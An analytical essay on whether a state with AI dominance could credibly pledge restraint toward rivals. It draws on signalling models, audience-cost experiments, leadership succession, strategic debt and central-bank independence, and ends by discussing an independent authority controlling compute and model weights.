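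Sunk costs are a worse way to reassure a rival. Suppose the leader spends a fortune on vaccines for its rival's citizens. Once it has spent the money, an aggressive leader still gains 60 by exploiting its dominance. The gesture could reassure the rival if only a restrained leader would pay for it, but an aggressive leader has more reason to pay. By avoiding war, an aggressive leader turns a loss of 20 into a gain of 60, so it would spend up to 80. A restrained leader only avoids the loss of 20, so it would spend no more than 20, and any gesture too expensive for an aggressive leader would be far too expensive for a restrained one. The same calculation applies to instalment costs. Patell and Guest do accept that sunk costs could help indirectly, because voters may resent the waste if the leader later breaks its word, which would add to the penalty.

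Patell and Guest took this classification from Quek (2020), *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The fourth kind is a reducible cost, which the leader incurs in advance and recovers by keeping its word, like a deposit. Quek found in experiments that all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. This result is more hopeful for sunk and instalment costs than Patell and Guest's. They argue that standard signalling models do not apply here, because a state with AI dominance could fight at almost no risk. Real governments may also find a costly gesture more reassuring than the theory implies they should.

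Observers can tell the two types apart under one further assumption. Suppose an aggressive leader also fears that its rival will catch up if the leader leaves its dominance unused, and let this prospect lower the leader's payoff by *r*. Then the leader will refuse to tie its hands, and so reveal its type, if *m* is at least *V_D* + *c* and *r* is at least *c*. In the example, *m* must be at least 80 and *r* at least 20. Such a leader would rather fight now than hold back later or take the penalty for breaking its promise.

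Some governments may think that way, but the penalty has to exceed *V_D*, so a modest reputation would still not be enough to make them keep a pledge. The game also assumes that a leader's type never changes, although new leaders may bring new aims.

### How much does a broken assurance cost?

Political scientists call the penalty for breaking a public promise an audience cost. The audience can be voters at home or governments and publics abroad.

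Most research on voters concerns leaders who threaten to use force and then back down. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) also tested the opposite case, in which a leader promises to stay out of a conflict and then uses force. In the summer of 2014 the researchers recruited 2,226 people online and described a foreign country's invasion of its neighbour. When the US president promised to stay out and then sent troops, 41 per cent approved, compared with 53 per cent when the president had threatened to intervene and did so. Breaking the promise therefore lowered approval by 12 points, while backing down from a threat lowered it by 22.

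The penalty almost disappeared when the president cited new information that intervention was in the national interest and military experts agreed. Approval rose to 51 per cent, and the remaining gap of two points could easily be chance. A government that wanted to drop an AI pledge would probably have little trouble finding new information to justify it. In a 2023 replication, Takei and Paolino did not find the original penalty for breaking a promise to stay out, so the penalty may depend on the time and the circumstances.

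In *Promises or policies?*, a study of trade agreements, Chaudoin stresses that voters also judge the policy itself, whatever their leader promised. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the president broke the promise in order to help the victim of an invasion. A president who broke a promise in order to exploit another country would have a weaker moral case but perhaps more to offer voters.

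Audiences abroad seem to care about a state's record. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about a hypothetical crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands (which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus) and said it looked forward to peaceful relations afterwards. Some read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Each respondent also read either that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam about other islands or that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

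Respondents then judged, on a five-point scale, whether China would leave American forces in the region alone if it got the islands. Chinese superiority lowered their confidence by 0.18 points, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. A good record also made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. Cebul and colleagues found no sign that the record mattered less when China was stronger. That is encouraging for a leading state, though superiority in one region is much less than AI dominance.

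This experiment compared a China that had kept its agreement with one that had bullied its neighbour, so some of the effect may come from dislike of aggression rather than of broken promises. A survey experiment by Takei (2025), which Patell and Guest cite, separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a huge military build-up. Half of them also read that the build-up went against an earlier commitment, either China's promise of a "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War. All then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

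News of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and the share of respondents likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that could have been chance. Americans seem to forgive an ally more readily than a rival. If other countries' citizens do the same, a dominant state's allies may punish it only lightly for breaking its word, although it would miss their cooperation most.

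But the respondents were no less willing to work with either government after learning of the broken commitment. In the formula above, *P* is what other states withhold from the leader, such as trade, bases or scientific cooperation. The experiment suggests that people can still want to deal with a country they no longer believe.

Hypothetical questions put to citizens are weak evidence about what governments would do, but the record of American diplomacy fits the finding that power makes assurances harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues cite a review of 15 prominent American attempts to coerce other states, which found that none fully succeeded even though the United States could carry out its threats. They suggest that some targets expected punishment even if they complied. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was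 inevitable and dismissed its later promises of restraint. Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) examines the same difficulty in the nuclear talks with Iran.

Cebul and colleagues also mention Libya, where American assurances worked at first. In 2003 the United States assured Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, that it would not seek to overthrow him, and he then dismantled his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, arguably breaking its assurances.

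As the previous section explained, evidence of good intentions alone cannot remove a later incentive to cheat. Cebul and colleagues add that the fear of losing a good reputation might remove it, if the reputation is valuable enough. But *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* reports that in past crises, audience costs made conflict less likely only when the main worry was something other than whether a state could commit itself. With AI dominance, the main worry would be whether the dominant state could commit itself.

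### What a tyrant would lose

Even a dominant state would lose something by breaking its word. Patell and Guest point out that such a state could use its AI to outgrow and out-invent its rivals while keeping its word, and others would admire its success. If it broke its pledge, it would have to rule people who feared and resented it. They think this loss could be significant but probably not enough by itself to make a pledge credible.

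How much a dominant state would lose by breaking its word depends on what it still needs from other people. Foreigners who trust a country bring it ideas and investment, and some move there to work. When they accept its rules, they also obey them without being watched. AI could make this trust less valuable by doing research and making policing cheaper.

But the temptation may shrink too. *V_D* measures only what exploitation adds to the ordinary benefits of peace. A country that AI has already made very rich might gain little by taking wealth from poorer ones, and even a modest loss of goodwill could then deter it. This makes the pledge more believable when the fear is that the leading state will plunder others.

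A dominant state's concern for its reputation helps much less if other countries fear that it will impose its values. A government that wants them to adopt its religion or political system can't achieve that just by growing richer, and it may decide that the goal is worth the foreign resentment.

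## What changes when a new leader inherits the pledge?

In an example from the previous section, a leader who would gain 100 by breaking an AI pledge kept it because the penalties added up to 190. Suppose that leader loses an election to someone who wants other countries to share the nation's faith and therefore values the same breach at 250. Other states are as strong as before and the penalties still add up to 190, but the new leader breaks the pledge.

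This is a type shift, not time inconsistency, because the new president never wanted the promise and might have refused to make it. Solving one problem may not solve the other. A penalty just large enough to hold the original government to its pledge solves that government's time inconsistency, but it is too small to deter a successor who values a breach more. A ruling party could prevent the type shift by promoting only people who sincerely share the founder's goals, but each of them would still face the founder's temptation to break the pledge once the neighbours depended on the leading state's AI. Keeping one leader in office for thirty years avoids succession, but the same temptation remains, and the leader's aims can also change.

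### How much risk a rival will accept

Patell and Guest added type shifts to their signalling game. The leader is restrained when it makes its pledge, but there is a probability *p* that it will have turned aggressive by the time it is dominant. By the same rule as before, the rival holds off from a preventive war only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*

where *c* is what a war would cost the rival and *V_B* is what it would lose if the leader exploited its dominance. With the previous section's invented numbers (20 and 100), the limit is 0.2.

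Every government that inherits dominance gets its own chance to break a pledge meant to last for decades. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each succession carries a 5 per cent chance of a government that breaks the pledge. The chance that *n* successors all keep it is 0.95 to the power of *n*. The total risk of a breach is 18.5 per cent after four successions and 22.6 per cent after five, which is over the limit. If leaders change every four years, the fifth successor takes office after twenty years. A rival that trusts the present government completely might still attack now because it fears that a later one will break the pledge.

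The limit depends on how bad a war would be. If the war might turn nuclear and *c* is 60, the limit rises to 0.6 and the rival would tolerate 17 successions. The limit also rises if the rival doubts that dominance will ever arrive. If it gives dominance an even chance, it would accept a risk of up to 0.4, which allows nine successions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of such AI will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. But it also warns that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. That would be most likely if the state could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

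Patell and Guest's calculation may also overstate how many successions the leading state's rival will tolerate, because it assumes the rival is certain of the present government's restraint, which the pledge alone cannot prove. If the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the present government is already aggressive, the total risk is 18.8 per cent after two successions and 22.8 per cent after three, so the rival tolerates only two.

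### Do successors resemble each other?

Leaders of the same country often come from the same parties and schools, but the 5 per cent calculation treats each succession as independent. A rival might instead see one chance in four that the leading state's politics are dangerous, in which case each new government has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the pledge, and otherwise no risk. The first succession still carries a 5 per cent risk, but the total risk of a broken pledge passes 20 per cent only at the eighth succession instead of the fifth, and it can never exceed 25 per cent.

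The risk could also grow from one succession to the next. Patell and Guest think rivals may expect the leading state to become more aggressive as it nears dominance, partly because no official has ever handled so much power. If the chance of a pledge-breaking government is 2 per cent at the first succession and doubles at each one after that, the chance of at least one such government by the fourth is about 27 per cent.

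Neither calculation covers a leader who changes in office. For that case, Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, which gives the rival fresh evidence of what the leading state wants. This evidence is most useful before the leading state becomes dominant, while the rival can still act on it. But if the evidence is unfavorable, the rival may start the war that the pledge was meant to prevent.

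### When turnover does no harm

As the previous section showed, even an aggressive leader keeps the pledge if *m*, the penalty for breaking it, is at least as large as *V_D*, the gain from exploiting dominance. The rival then has no reason to care how many leaders take office or which type they are.

Type shifts do not threaten the outcome in which both types make the pledge and then keep it, although Patell and Guest present them as a threat. That outcome exists only when *m* is at least *V_D*, and a restrained leader who turned aggressive would then keep the pledge anyway. Patell and Guest's limit of *c*/*V_B* therefore applies only where the penalty is too small to deter the aggressive type.

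This doesn't save many real pledges. The game has only one aggressive type, with one *V_D*, whereas real successors would differ in how much they wanted to dominate others. A rival should worry about the chance that some successor's *V_D* will exceed *m*. Suppose 5 per cent of possible successors value exploitation at more than 60, and 1 per cent value it at more than 150. Raising the penalty from 60 to 150 cuts the risk at each succession from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, so the rival with a limit of 0.2 would tolerate 22 successions instead of four.

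The people who design a pledge should set a penalty that would deter the worst plausible successor, not just the government that signs it. A penalty that is enough to deter a cautious founder may not deter the kind of leader other countries fear. A different kind of penalty may also be needed, since lost trade matters little to a president who cares mainly about winning converts. No penalty will deter a leader who would accept any consequence, but a rival can tolerate that risk if such leaders are rare enough.

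The penalty also has to stay large. A power shift that lowers *m* can turn a harmless type shift into a harmful one.

### What governments do when they expect to lose office

A government that wants its pledge to last and expects a hostile successor has a reason to act before it leaves office. Economists have studied the same motive in public borrowing.

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that alternate in office and want to spend public money on different things. Neither can bind the taxes or spending of later governments, even those of its own party, but it can leave them debts. Suppose a party that cares only about defence borrows 100 to buy weapons, and the next government must cut spending by 100 to repay the loan (ignoring interest). If the party is certain of re-election, the cut will fall on its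 own defence budget, so it gains nothing by borrowing. If it has a 60 per cent chance of losing to a party that spends only on welfare, it can expect to bear just 40 of the cut, with the other 60 falling on welfare spending it does not value.

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, governments borrow more when the parties disagree more and when the incumbent is more likely to lose. A government sure of staying in power would aim for no debt. The paper opens with a remark from the *New York Times* that President Reagan secretly loved his deficit because it discouraged new welfare spending.

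Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, considered parties that disagree about how much to spend rather than what to spend on. A conservative government that knows a bigger spender will replace it can cut taxes and borrow, which leaves its successor with less money. Spending then ends up between the levels each government would have chosen if it were always in power, so the conservatives get only part of what they want. If they are stubborn, which roughly means that they care more about holding spending down than about the economic harm of low taxes now and high taxes later, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power. A big-spending government that expects to lose has the opposite incentive, to pay off debt so that its thrifty successor will be tempted to spend more.

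Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested both theories on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. Right-wing local governments certain of defeat left 15 per cent more debt than those certain of staying in office, while left-wing governments certain of defeat left 11 per cent less. This fits Persson and Svensson's theory but not Alesina and Tabellini's, which implies that both sides would borrow more.

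Pettersson Lidbom could not observe what the politicians expected, so he estimated their chance of defeat from election results and from how often power changed hands in each municipality. Municipalities where power changes hands often may borrow differently for other reasons. Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt to bind their successors, though he argues that they covered too few elections or compared countries that were too different. The Swedish result is good evidence that some politicians try to do this, but local councils are very different from a state that leads the world in AI.

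The economist Amihai Glazer similarly argued in 1989 that a government prefers public projects that last when it isn't sure its successors will support a programme. For example, it might build a bridge instead of subsidising a ferry, because the next government can cancel the subsidy in its first budget but won't pull down the bridge.

A government that feared for its AI pledge could constrain its successor, much as a government can by leaving debt. Besides promising not to interfere in a neighbour's schools, it could help the neighbour build data centres and train its own engineers. The next president would then have less power over the neighbour to abuse. If the government only made a promise, a successor could undo it by retracting it. Debt constrains a later government only if that government repays it, which Alesina and Tabellini assumed it would.

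A government that disliked the pledge could use the same method. If it expected to lose to a party that would honour the pledge, it could spend its last year building its own political values into the AI systems used in the neighbour's classrooms. The new government might apologise and start replacing the systems, but it could not undo what the pupils had already learned.

If Alesina and Tabellini's reasoning about debt also applies to pledges, governments will try hardest to bind their successors in countries where the parties disagree most about the pledge. A rival state also has the most to fear from elections in those countries.

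### Would a group of leaders be steadier?

Sharing power among many people limits how much one extreme successor can change the group's aims, but a group can be time-inconsistent even when none of its members is. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that when people discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent, unless it lets one person dictate or sometimes picks a plan when another would suit everyone better.

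Two ministers with an equal say are enough to show this. One is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, and the other is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. Next year their state can break its pledge for an immediate gain of 100, or keep it and receive 137 a year later from other countries' trust. The ministers add up what each option is worth to them, first when they make the plan this year and again when the time comes. (The numbers are invented.)

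| | Break the pledge | Keep the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| This year: impatient minister | 50 | 34 |
| This year: patient minister | 90 | 111 |
| **This year: total** | **140** | **145** |
| Next year: impatient minister | 100 | 69 |
| Next year: patient minister | 100 | 123 |
| **Next year: total** | **200** | **192** |

This year two ministers, one patient and one impatient, sincerely plan to keep the pledge. Next year they break it, though neither has changed their mind. The impatient minister always wanted to break it, but from a year away cares little about either outcome, so the patient minister's wish to keep it prevails. Once the gain from breaking the pledge is immediate, the impatient minister cares a great deal and prevails instead.

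The ministers could avoid the reversal by agreeing to give the impatient minister less say each year, but that minister would have little reason to accept. A group's votes can also be circular, as Jackson and Yariv showed. A majority might prefer keeping the pledge to amending it, amending it to dropping it, and dropping it to keeping it. Whoever sets the order of the votes could then decide what happens to the pledge.

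Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people acted as planners for a group. Three quarters of them showed a present bias, giving extra weight to immediate rewards, and fewer than 2 per cent chose consistently over time. A committee may therefore protect a pledge from one fanatical successor and still break it when doing so offers an immediate reward. Observers abroad could be unable to distinguish this from a type shift.

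### Whose reputation is it?

A successor's reasons for keeping an inherited pledge also depend on whether other countries judge the state as a whole or each leader separately. If they judge the state, a new leader inherits the trust that earlier ones earned and can lose it by breaking the pledge. Otherwise, that trust disappears when the old leader leaves, and the new one has less to lose by breaking the pledge.

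In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that people attach reputations to both leaders and countries. In August 2014 they gave 1,804 Americans a description of a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, A and B. Some read that A had stood firm in earlier disputes, and others that it had backed down. The descriptions also varied in whether A had changed leaders since then and how much control its leader had over foreign policy. The perceived chance that A would stand firm was 80 per cent among those who read that it had done so before, compared with 35 per cent among those who read that it had backed down.

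When A's leader had complete control of foreign policy, the record moved people's estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. More than half of the effect remained after a change of leader. Having the same leader still mattered when the leader had very little control, but less. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, which described a crisis between the United States and Iran in detail, but keeping the same leader made a smaller difference there (11 points for a powerful leader and 5 for a weak one).

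Both experiments were about resolve, and people may not judge a record of keeping promises in the same way. Evidence from real crises is hard to get. *Leaders, States, and Reputations* (Wu and Wolford 2018) explains that leaders who would lose a lot of reputation by some action tend to avoid it, so historians rarely see that loss happen.

If the pattern holds for pledges, a successor inherits a good part of the state's reputation, and more of it where institutions limit what one leader can do. Renshon and colleagues add that observers have good reason to judge the state when its leaders resemble one another. A country whose parties all support the pledge would then benefit because each succession is less risky and each new leader has more inherited trust to lose. Where the opposition campaigns against the pledge, foreigners would be sensible to start doubting it as soon as the opposition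 wins an election.

A new president could also disown a pledge by breaking with a discredited predecessor and presenting the pledge as that predecessor's mistake. When Soviet leaders set out to discredit Stalin after his death, American officials wondered whether they hoped a complete break with him would win them respect abroad.

Other countries could respond by aiming the penalty at the leader rather than the country. McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* compares two ways of punishing a cheat in a repeated game between two countries. Each country receives a payoff of 3 a year when both cooperate and 2 when both cheat. A country that cheats a cooperating partner receives 4 that year, and the partner receives 1. If the partner's threat is never to cooperate with that country again, it deters cheating only when the discount factor (the weight a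 country gives next year's payoff relative to this year's) is at least 0.5.

Alternatively, the partner can refuse to deal with the leader who cheated but resume cooperation as soon as someone else takes over. This gives citizens a reason to remove the leader, because cooperation brings them an extra 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would accept a one-time loss of up to 9 to get it back. A leader who values each year in office at 10 will then cooperate even with a discount factor of about 0.09, so the threat can restrain very short-sighted leaders. It has this advantage only if citizens can remove the leaders of both countries without losing much. Oddly, voters may be glad that their leader cheated and still remove the leader to end the punishment.

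McGillivray and Smith use Jordan as their example of a fresh start. Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War because King Hussein had not enforced sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although its policies were much the same as Hussein's.

A threat of this kind would give a new president a reason to keep a predecessor's promise, because they could lose their job for breaking it. But the threat depends on voters missing the cooperation that other countries withdraw. If dominance makes that cooperation worth only 0.1 a year instead of 1, the same voters would accept a loss of no more than 0.9 to get it back, and the president would probably keep their job.

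Forgiving a country when it changes leaders can also be too generous. A dominant state that had used its AI to put a friendly party in power in a neighboring country could dismiss the president responsible, return to good terms with everyone, and still have that party in power. Other countries would do better to resume cooperation only when the new leader undoes the breach.

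## Can an independent body keep the pledge, as central banks keep inflation low?

A president who expects to be tempted to break an AI pledge, or fears a worse successor, could give the decision to a body that the government cannot easily command or dismiss. Economists call this delegation, and most rich countries delegate interest rates to an independent central bank for the same reason. A similar body could guard the pledge by refusing to let any government use the state's AI systems to dominate other countries. It would have to resist both a president who made the pledge but no longer gains from it and a successor who never wanted it.

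### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

In the inflation model, a government that chooses afresh each year delivers 4 per cent inflation, which everyone expects. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create a boom through surprise inflation. People know this and agree wages and prices with lower inflation in mind, so inflation falls. But the same dislike makes the banker less willing to help the economy after a shock.

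A simplified version of the model shows both effects. Let *y* be how far employment rises above its usual level, in per cent:

*y* = π − πᵉ − *s*

Here *s* is a shock, such as a jump in oil prices, which the banker can see but which nobody could foresee when agreeing wages. Society's loss is

(*y* − *k*)² + *w*π²

where *k* is how far above its usual level society would like employment to be, and *w* is how much it minds inflation. Take *k* = 4 and *w* = 1, with shocks of +5 and −5 equally likely (the numbers are invented). A banker who picks π after people have formed their expectations will choose

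π = *k*/*w* + *s*/(1 + *w*)

The first term is average inflation, which creates no jobs. The second term is useful because letting inflation rise after a bad shock saves some jobs. A stricter banker puts a higher weight on inflation in the formula, but society still judges the results by its own, lower weight.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Fall in employment after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
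|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society's) | 4% | 2.5% | 44.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 34 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5% | 41 |

Rogoff proved that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. If a banker who shares society's views becomes slightly stricter, average inflation falls at once. The response to shocks barely worsens, because it was already the best one and small departures from the best do little harm. With each further step the gain shrinks and the harm grows, and in the example the best weight is about 2.7. If the shocks were 10 instead of 5, a banker with a weight of 4 would leave society slightly worse off than one who shared its views (85 against 82).

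The guardians of an AI pledge would have the same fault. Suppose they care much more than the president does about staying out of other countries' affairs. They would refuse to try to sway a neighbour's election before a vote on a military base. But if criminals hijacked the neighbour's hospital systems and its government was too paralysed to ask for help, they might also refuse to let the leading state step in.

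How strict the guardians should be depends partly on how much the state could gain by breaking its pledge. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) showed that a central bank should be more independent when surprise inflation brings greater benefits. By the same reasoning, a state with a lot to gain from dominating others needs stricter guardians, and has to accept more of their mistakes in emergencies.

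### Overruling the banker, or paying for results

Susanne Lohmann suggested in 1992 that the government should be able to overrule a strict banker, but at a cost to itself. Suppose a rare shock of 10 strikes when people expect 1 per cent inflation. A banker with a weight of 4 would let inflation reach 3 per cent. The government would prefer 7.5 per cent, and imposing it would reduce society's loss by 40.5. If overruling the bank costs the government 20 in political trouble, it will go ahead. The banker can foresee this and raises inflation to about 4.3 per cent, just enough to make an override not worth its cost. After an ordinary shock of 5, the government would gain only 18 and leaves the banker alone. (The example ignores the slight rise in expected inflation once people understand the arrangement.)

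In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the central banker, because the banker always concedes enough to prevent it. In the example, the government would gain 4.5 by overruling the banker even in a year with no shock. If an override cost less than that, the banker would have to concede in ordinary years too.

In 1995, Carl Walsh proposed a contract under which the banker can share society's views but is penalized for each point of inflation. In the example, a penalty of 8 per point (on the same scale as society's loss) brings average inflation down to zero. Because the penalty is the same for each extra point, it does not distort the banker's response to shocks, and society's average loss falls to 28.5, lower than under any conservative banker. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson showed that an inflation target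 can achieve the same result if the government sets it below the rate it wants by the expected overshoot, which is 4 points here.

A strict central banker may still be useful alongside a contract. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider the case where wage negotiators already know something about the coming shock. The temptation to inflate then varies from year to year, and a contract that cannot cover every circumstance removes only part of it.

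Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that such contracts only move the problem to the government, which has to collect the penalty. Once people have agreed their wages, the government wants the boom as much as ever and would rather not penalize the banker, and people can foresee that too. McCallum also thought that a central bank could decline to chase a boom that it knows it cannot get on average. That is more hopeful, but it relies on the good judgment of whoever runs the bank.

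Even if a government can abolish an independent body, the body can still help if abolishing it takes time. A finance minister who controls interest rates can surprise wage negotiators overnight. Repealing a central bank's statute takes months of public argument, which gives the negotiators time to ask for higher wages. If a government could abolish its AI authority only slowly and in public, other countries would get a similar warning, but it would be useful only if they could still respond.

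### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published a comparison of 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks they rated the most independent, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent. New Zealand and Spain, with the lowest ratings, averaged 7.6 and 8.5 per cent. Growth and unemployment were no worse and no more erratic in the countries with independent banks, so Alesina and Summers found no sign of the drawback that Rogoff's model predicts.

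Later evidence is more mixed. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and concluded that central bank independence lowers inflation, even after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. But in a separate study of more than 100 countries between 1980 and 2005, they found a significant effect in only a minority.

Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with independent central banks have low inflation because a powerful group wants it, not because the central banks are independent. Banks and other lenders lose money when inflation rises, so where they have political influence, they defend the central bank and punish governments that interfere with it. In Posen's comparisons, legal independence explained nothing further once he had accounted for the lenders' influence. He also found that countries with independent central banks lost no less output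 than others when they brought inflation down. They should have lost less if people had believed the central banks' promises.

If Posen is right, an AI authority faces a serious difficulty, because the people it would protect mostly live abroad. Lenders can vote and lobby in the country whose central bank protects their savings, but a schoolteacher whose classroom relies on another country's AI can do neither there. The pledge would need supporters inside the leading state, perhaps companies that sell AI to foreign hospitals and would lose customers after a breach, though these companies might not object to a breach their customers never discovered.

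Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson asked in 2008 where central bank reform had worked. They expected it to have little effect where institutions already restrained the government, because policy there was already fairly good, or where rulers could ignore the new law. They found the largest falls in inflation in countries in between. Zimbabwe made its central bank independent in 1995, when inflation was around 20 per cent, and by 2008 it had one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

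By this pattern, an authority in China, where the central bank works under the government's leadership, would probably do very little to restrain the government. The pattern is harder to apply to the United States, where courts and Congress restrain a president much more at home than in dealings with foreigners. A new body might therefore add more restraint than the pattern suggests.

Acemoglu and his colleagues also found signs that public spending tended to rise where reform stopped governments from printing money, which suggests that politicians found another way to reward their supporters. Likewise, if an AI authority refused to let a president use one model, the president might turn to a contractor's model or to one that the armed forces had trained themselves.

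### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has strong legal protection. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Presidents have still pressured it, and such pressure can raise prices without any change in the law. Thomas Drechsel collected records of presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's campaign for looser monetary policy in the early 1970s to distinguish pressure from ordinary conversation. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, permanently raises prices by about 8 per cent without raising output.

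Carola Binder used analysts' reports on 118 central banks since 2010 to measure political pressure on them. She found that about a tenth of the banks face such pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence, and that inflation is higher and more persistent where they do. Governments may press harder when inflation is already a problem, so the pressure may not explain all of that difference.

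In 2025 President Trump went beyond pressuring the Fed and moved to install more governors of his own choosing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he was frustrated with the Fed for not cutting interest rates faster. When Adriana Kugler left in August, five months before her term ended, he replaced her with Stephen Miran, a White House economist who also wanted much lower rates. Later that month he became the first president to try to fire a governor when he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. He cited an allegation, which she denies, that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed.

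Cook sued, and the courts let her stay in her job while the case continued. Former officials, including all three living former Fed chairs, warned that removing her in the meantime would expose the Fed to political influence and weaken public confidence in it, according to Axios' *Supreme Court says Fed governor Cook can remain in job pending arguments* (2025).

Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook won *Trump v. Cook* in the Supreme Court by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. The majority held that a president must tell a governor the charges and give her a chance to answer before dismissing her. It rejected both the government's view that courts could not review a president's reasons and Cook's much narrower definition of "cause". The majority wrote that courts should ask whether the alleged misconduct shows that a governor is unfit for the post or is an excuse to find a "more congenial"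 replacement. If any past misstep could serve as an excuse, governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

The Supreme Court left Trump free to try again to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook, and within weeks he began to. NPR's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* reported in early August that the White House had written to Cook accusing her of at least "gross negligence" and demanding a response. Her lawyers replied on 26 August that the mortgage errors were inadvertent and that she had been open with her lender. Axios' *Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) described the next step as Trump's. At that point Cook was still a governor, and no court had ruled on the mortgage allegations themselves.

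Other agencies fared much worse. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. His only stated reason was that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that courts had at first applied this precedent broadly to protect the members of such commissions. A president may now dismiss at will any official who wields the president's executive power.

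The two rulings make what Lohmann calls the cost of overruling a body much higher for the Fed than for the Federal Trade Commission. To overrule the Fed, a president must bring a written charge, allow a reply, give a "substantial" reason and probably spend years in court. Overruling the Commission now takes little more than a letter. The majority justified the difference on the grounds that the Fed resembles the national banks of 1791 and 1816. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds that historical argument weak, and concludes that the Fed is an exception because most of the justices thought political control of money would be too damaging. It still expects the five-vote majority to last.

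The change of chair was less dramatic than the attempt to remove Cook. According to Brookings, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the previous chair, Jerome Powell, in late 2025 over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. It dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would otherwise have blocked Kevin Warsh's nomination as chair. Warsh was in charge by June, when Scripps News' *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely* (2026) described high inflation and uncertainty about his views. On 1 July he said that the Fed would remain independent and bring inflation down. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026), this probably ruled out the interest rate cuts that Trump wanted.

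Warsh's statement mildly supports delegation because it suggests that a president cannot count on an appointee's obedience. But presidents can still gradually gain control of any independent board through appointments. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years, and a president who serves for eight years can fill four seats, a majority, even if nobody leaves early. An AI authority with the same design would delay a type shift by several years. If voters kept choosing presidents who opposed the pledge, the authority would eventually have a majority that opposed it too.

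### What an AI authority would have to control

The Fed is powerful because it sets interest rates itself rather than advising on them. To be as useful, an AI authority would need to control something the government cannot do without.

Computing power is the easiest to control. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide, and an authority could own the chips or decide who may use them. This would help it stop the government from training a new model to manipulate foreign voters. It would help less against the misuse of an existing model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

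The authority would therefore also need custody of the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so custody fails if a single copy leaks. Engineers could encrypt the weights and split the key among several people, so that no general or minister could run the model alone, but the people who maintain the system would still be a weak point.

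Even perfect custody of the model would not be enough, because officials could still use a legitimate model for illegitimate purposes. For example, the leading state's AI might be running a neighbour's broadcasting service with everyone's consent when an official asks for a small change to how it summarises the news. To prevent this, the authority would have to approve changes in how the systems operate abroad and inspect them afterwards. It would therefore need to read intelligence agencies' secret instructions, which governments seldom show to outsiders.

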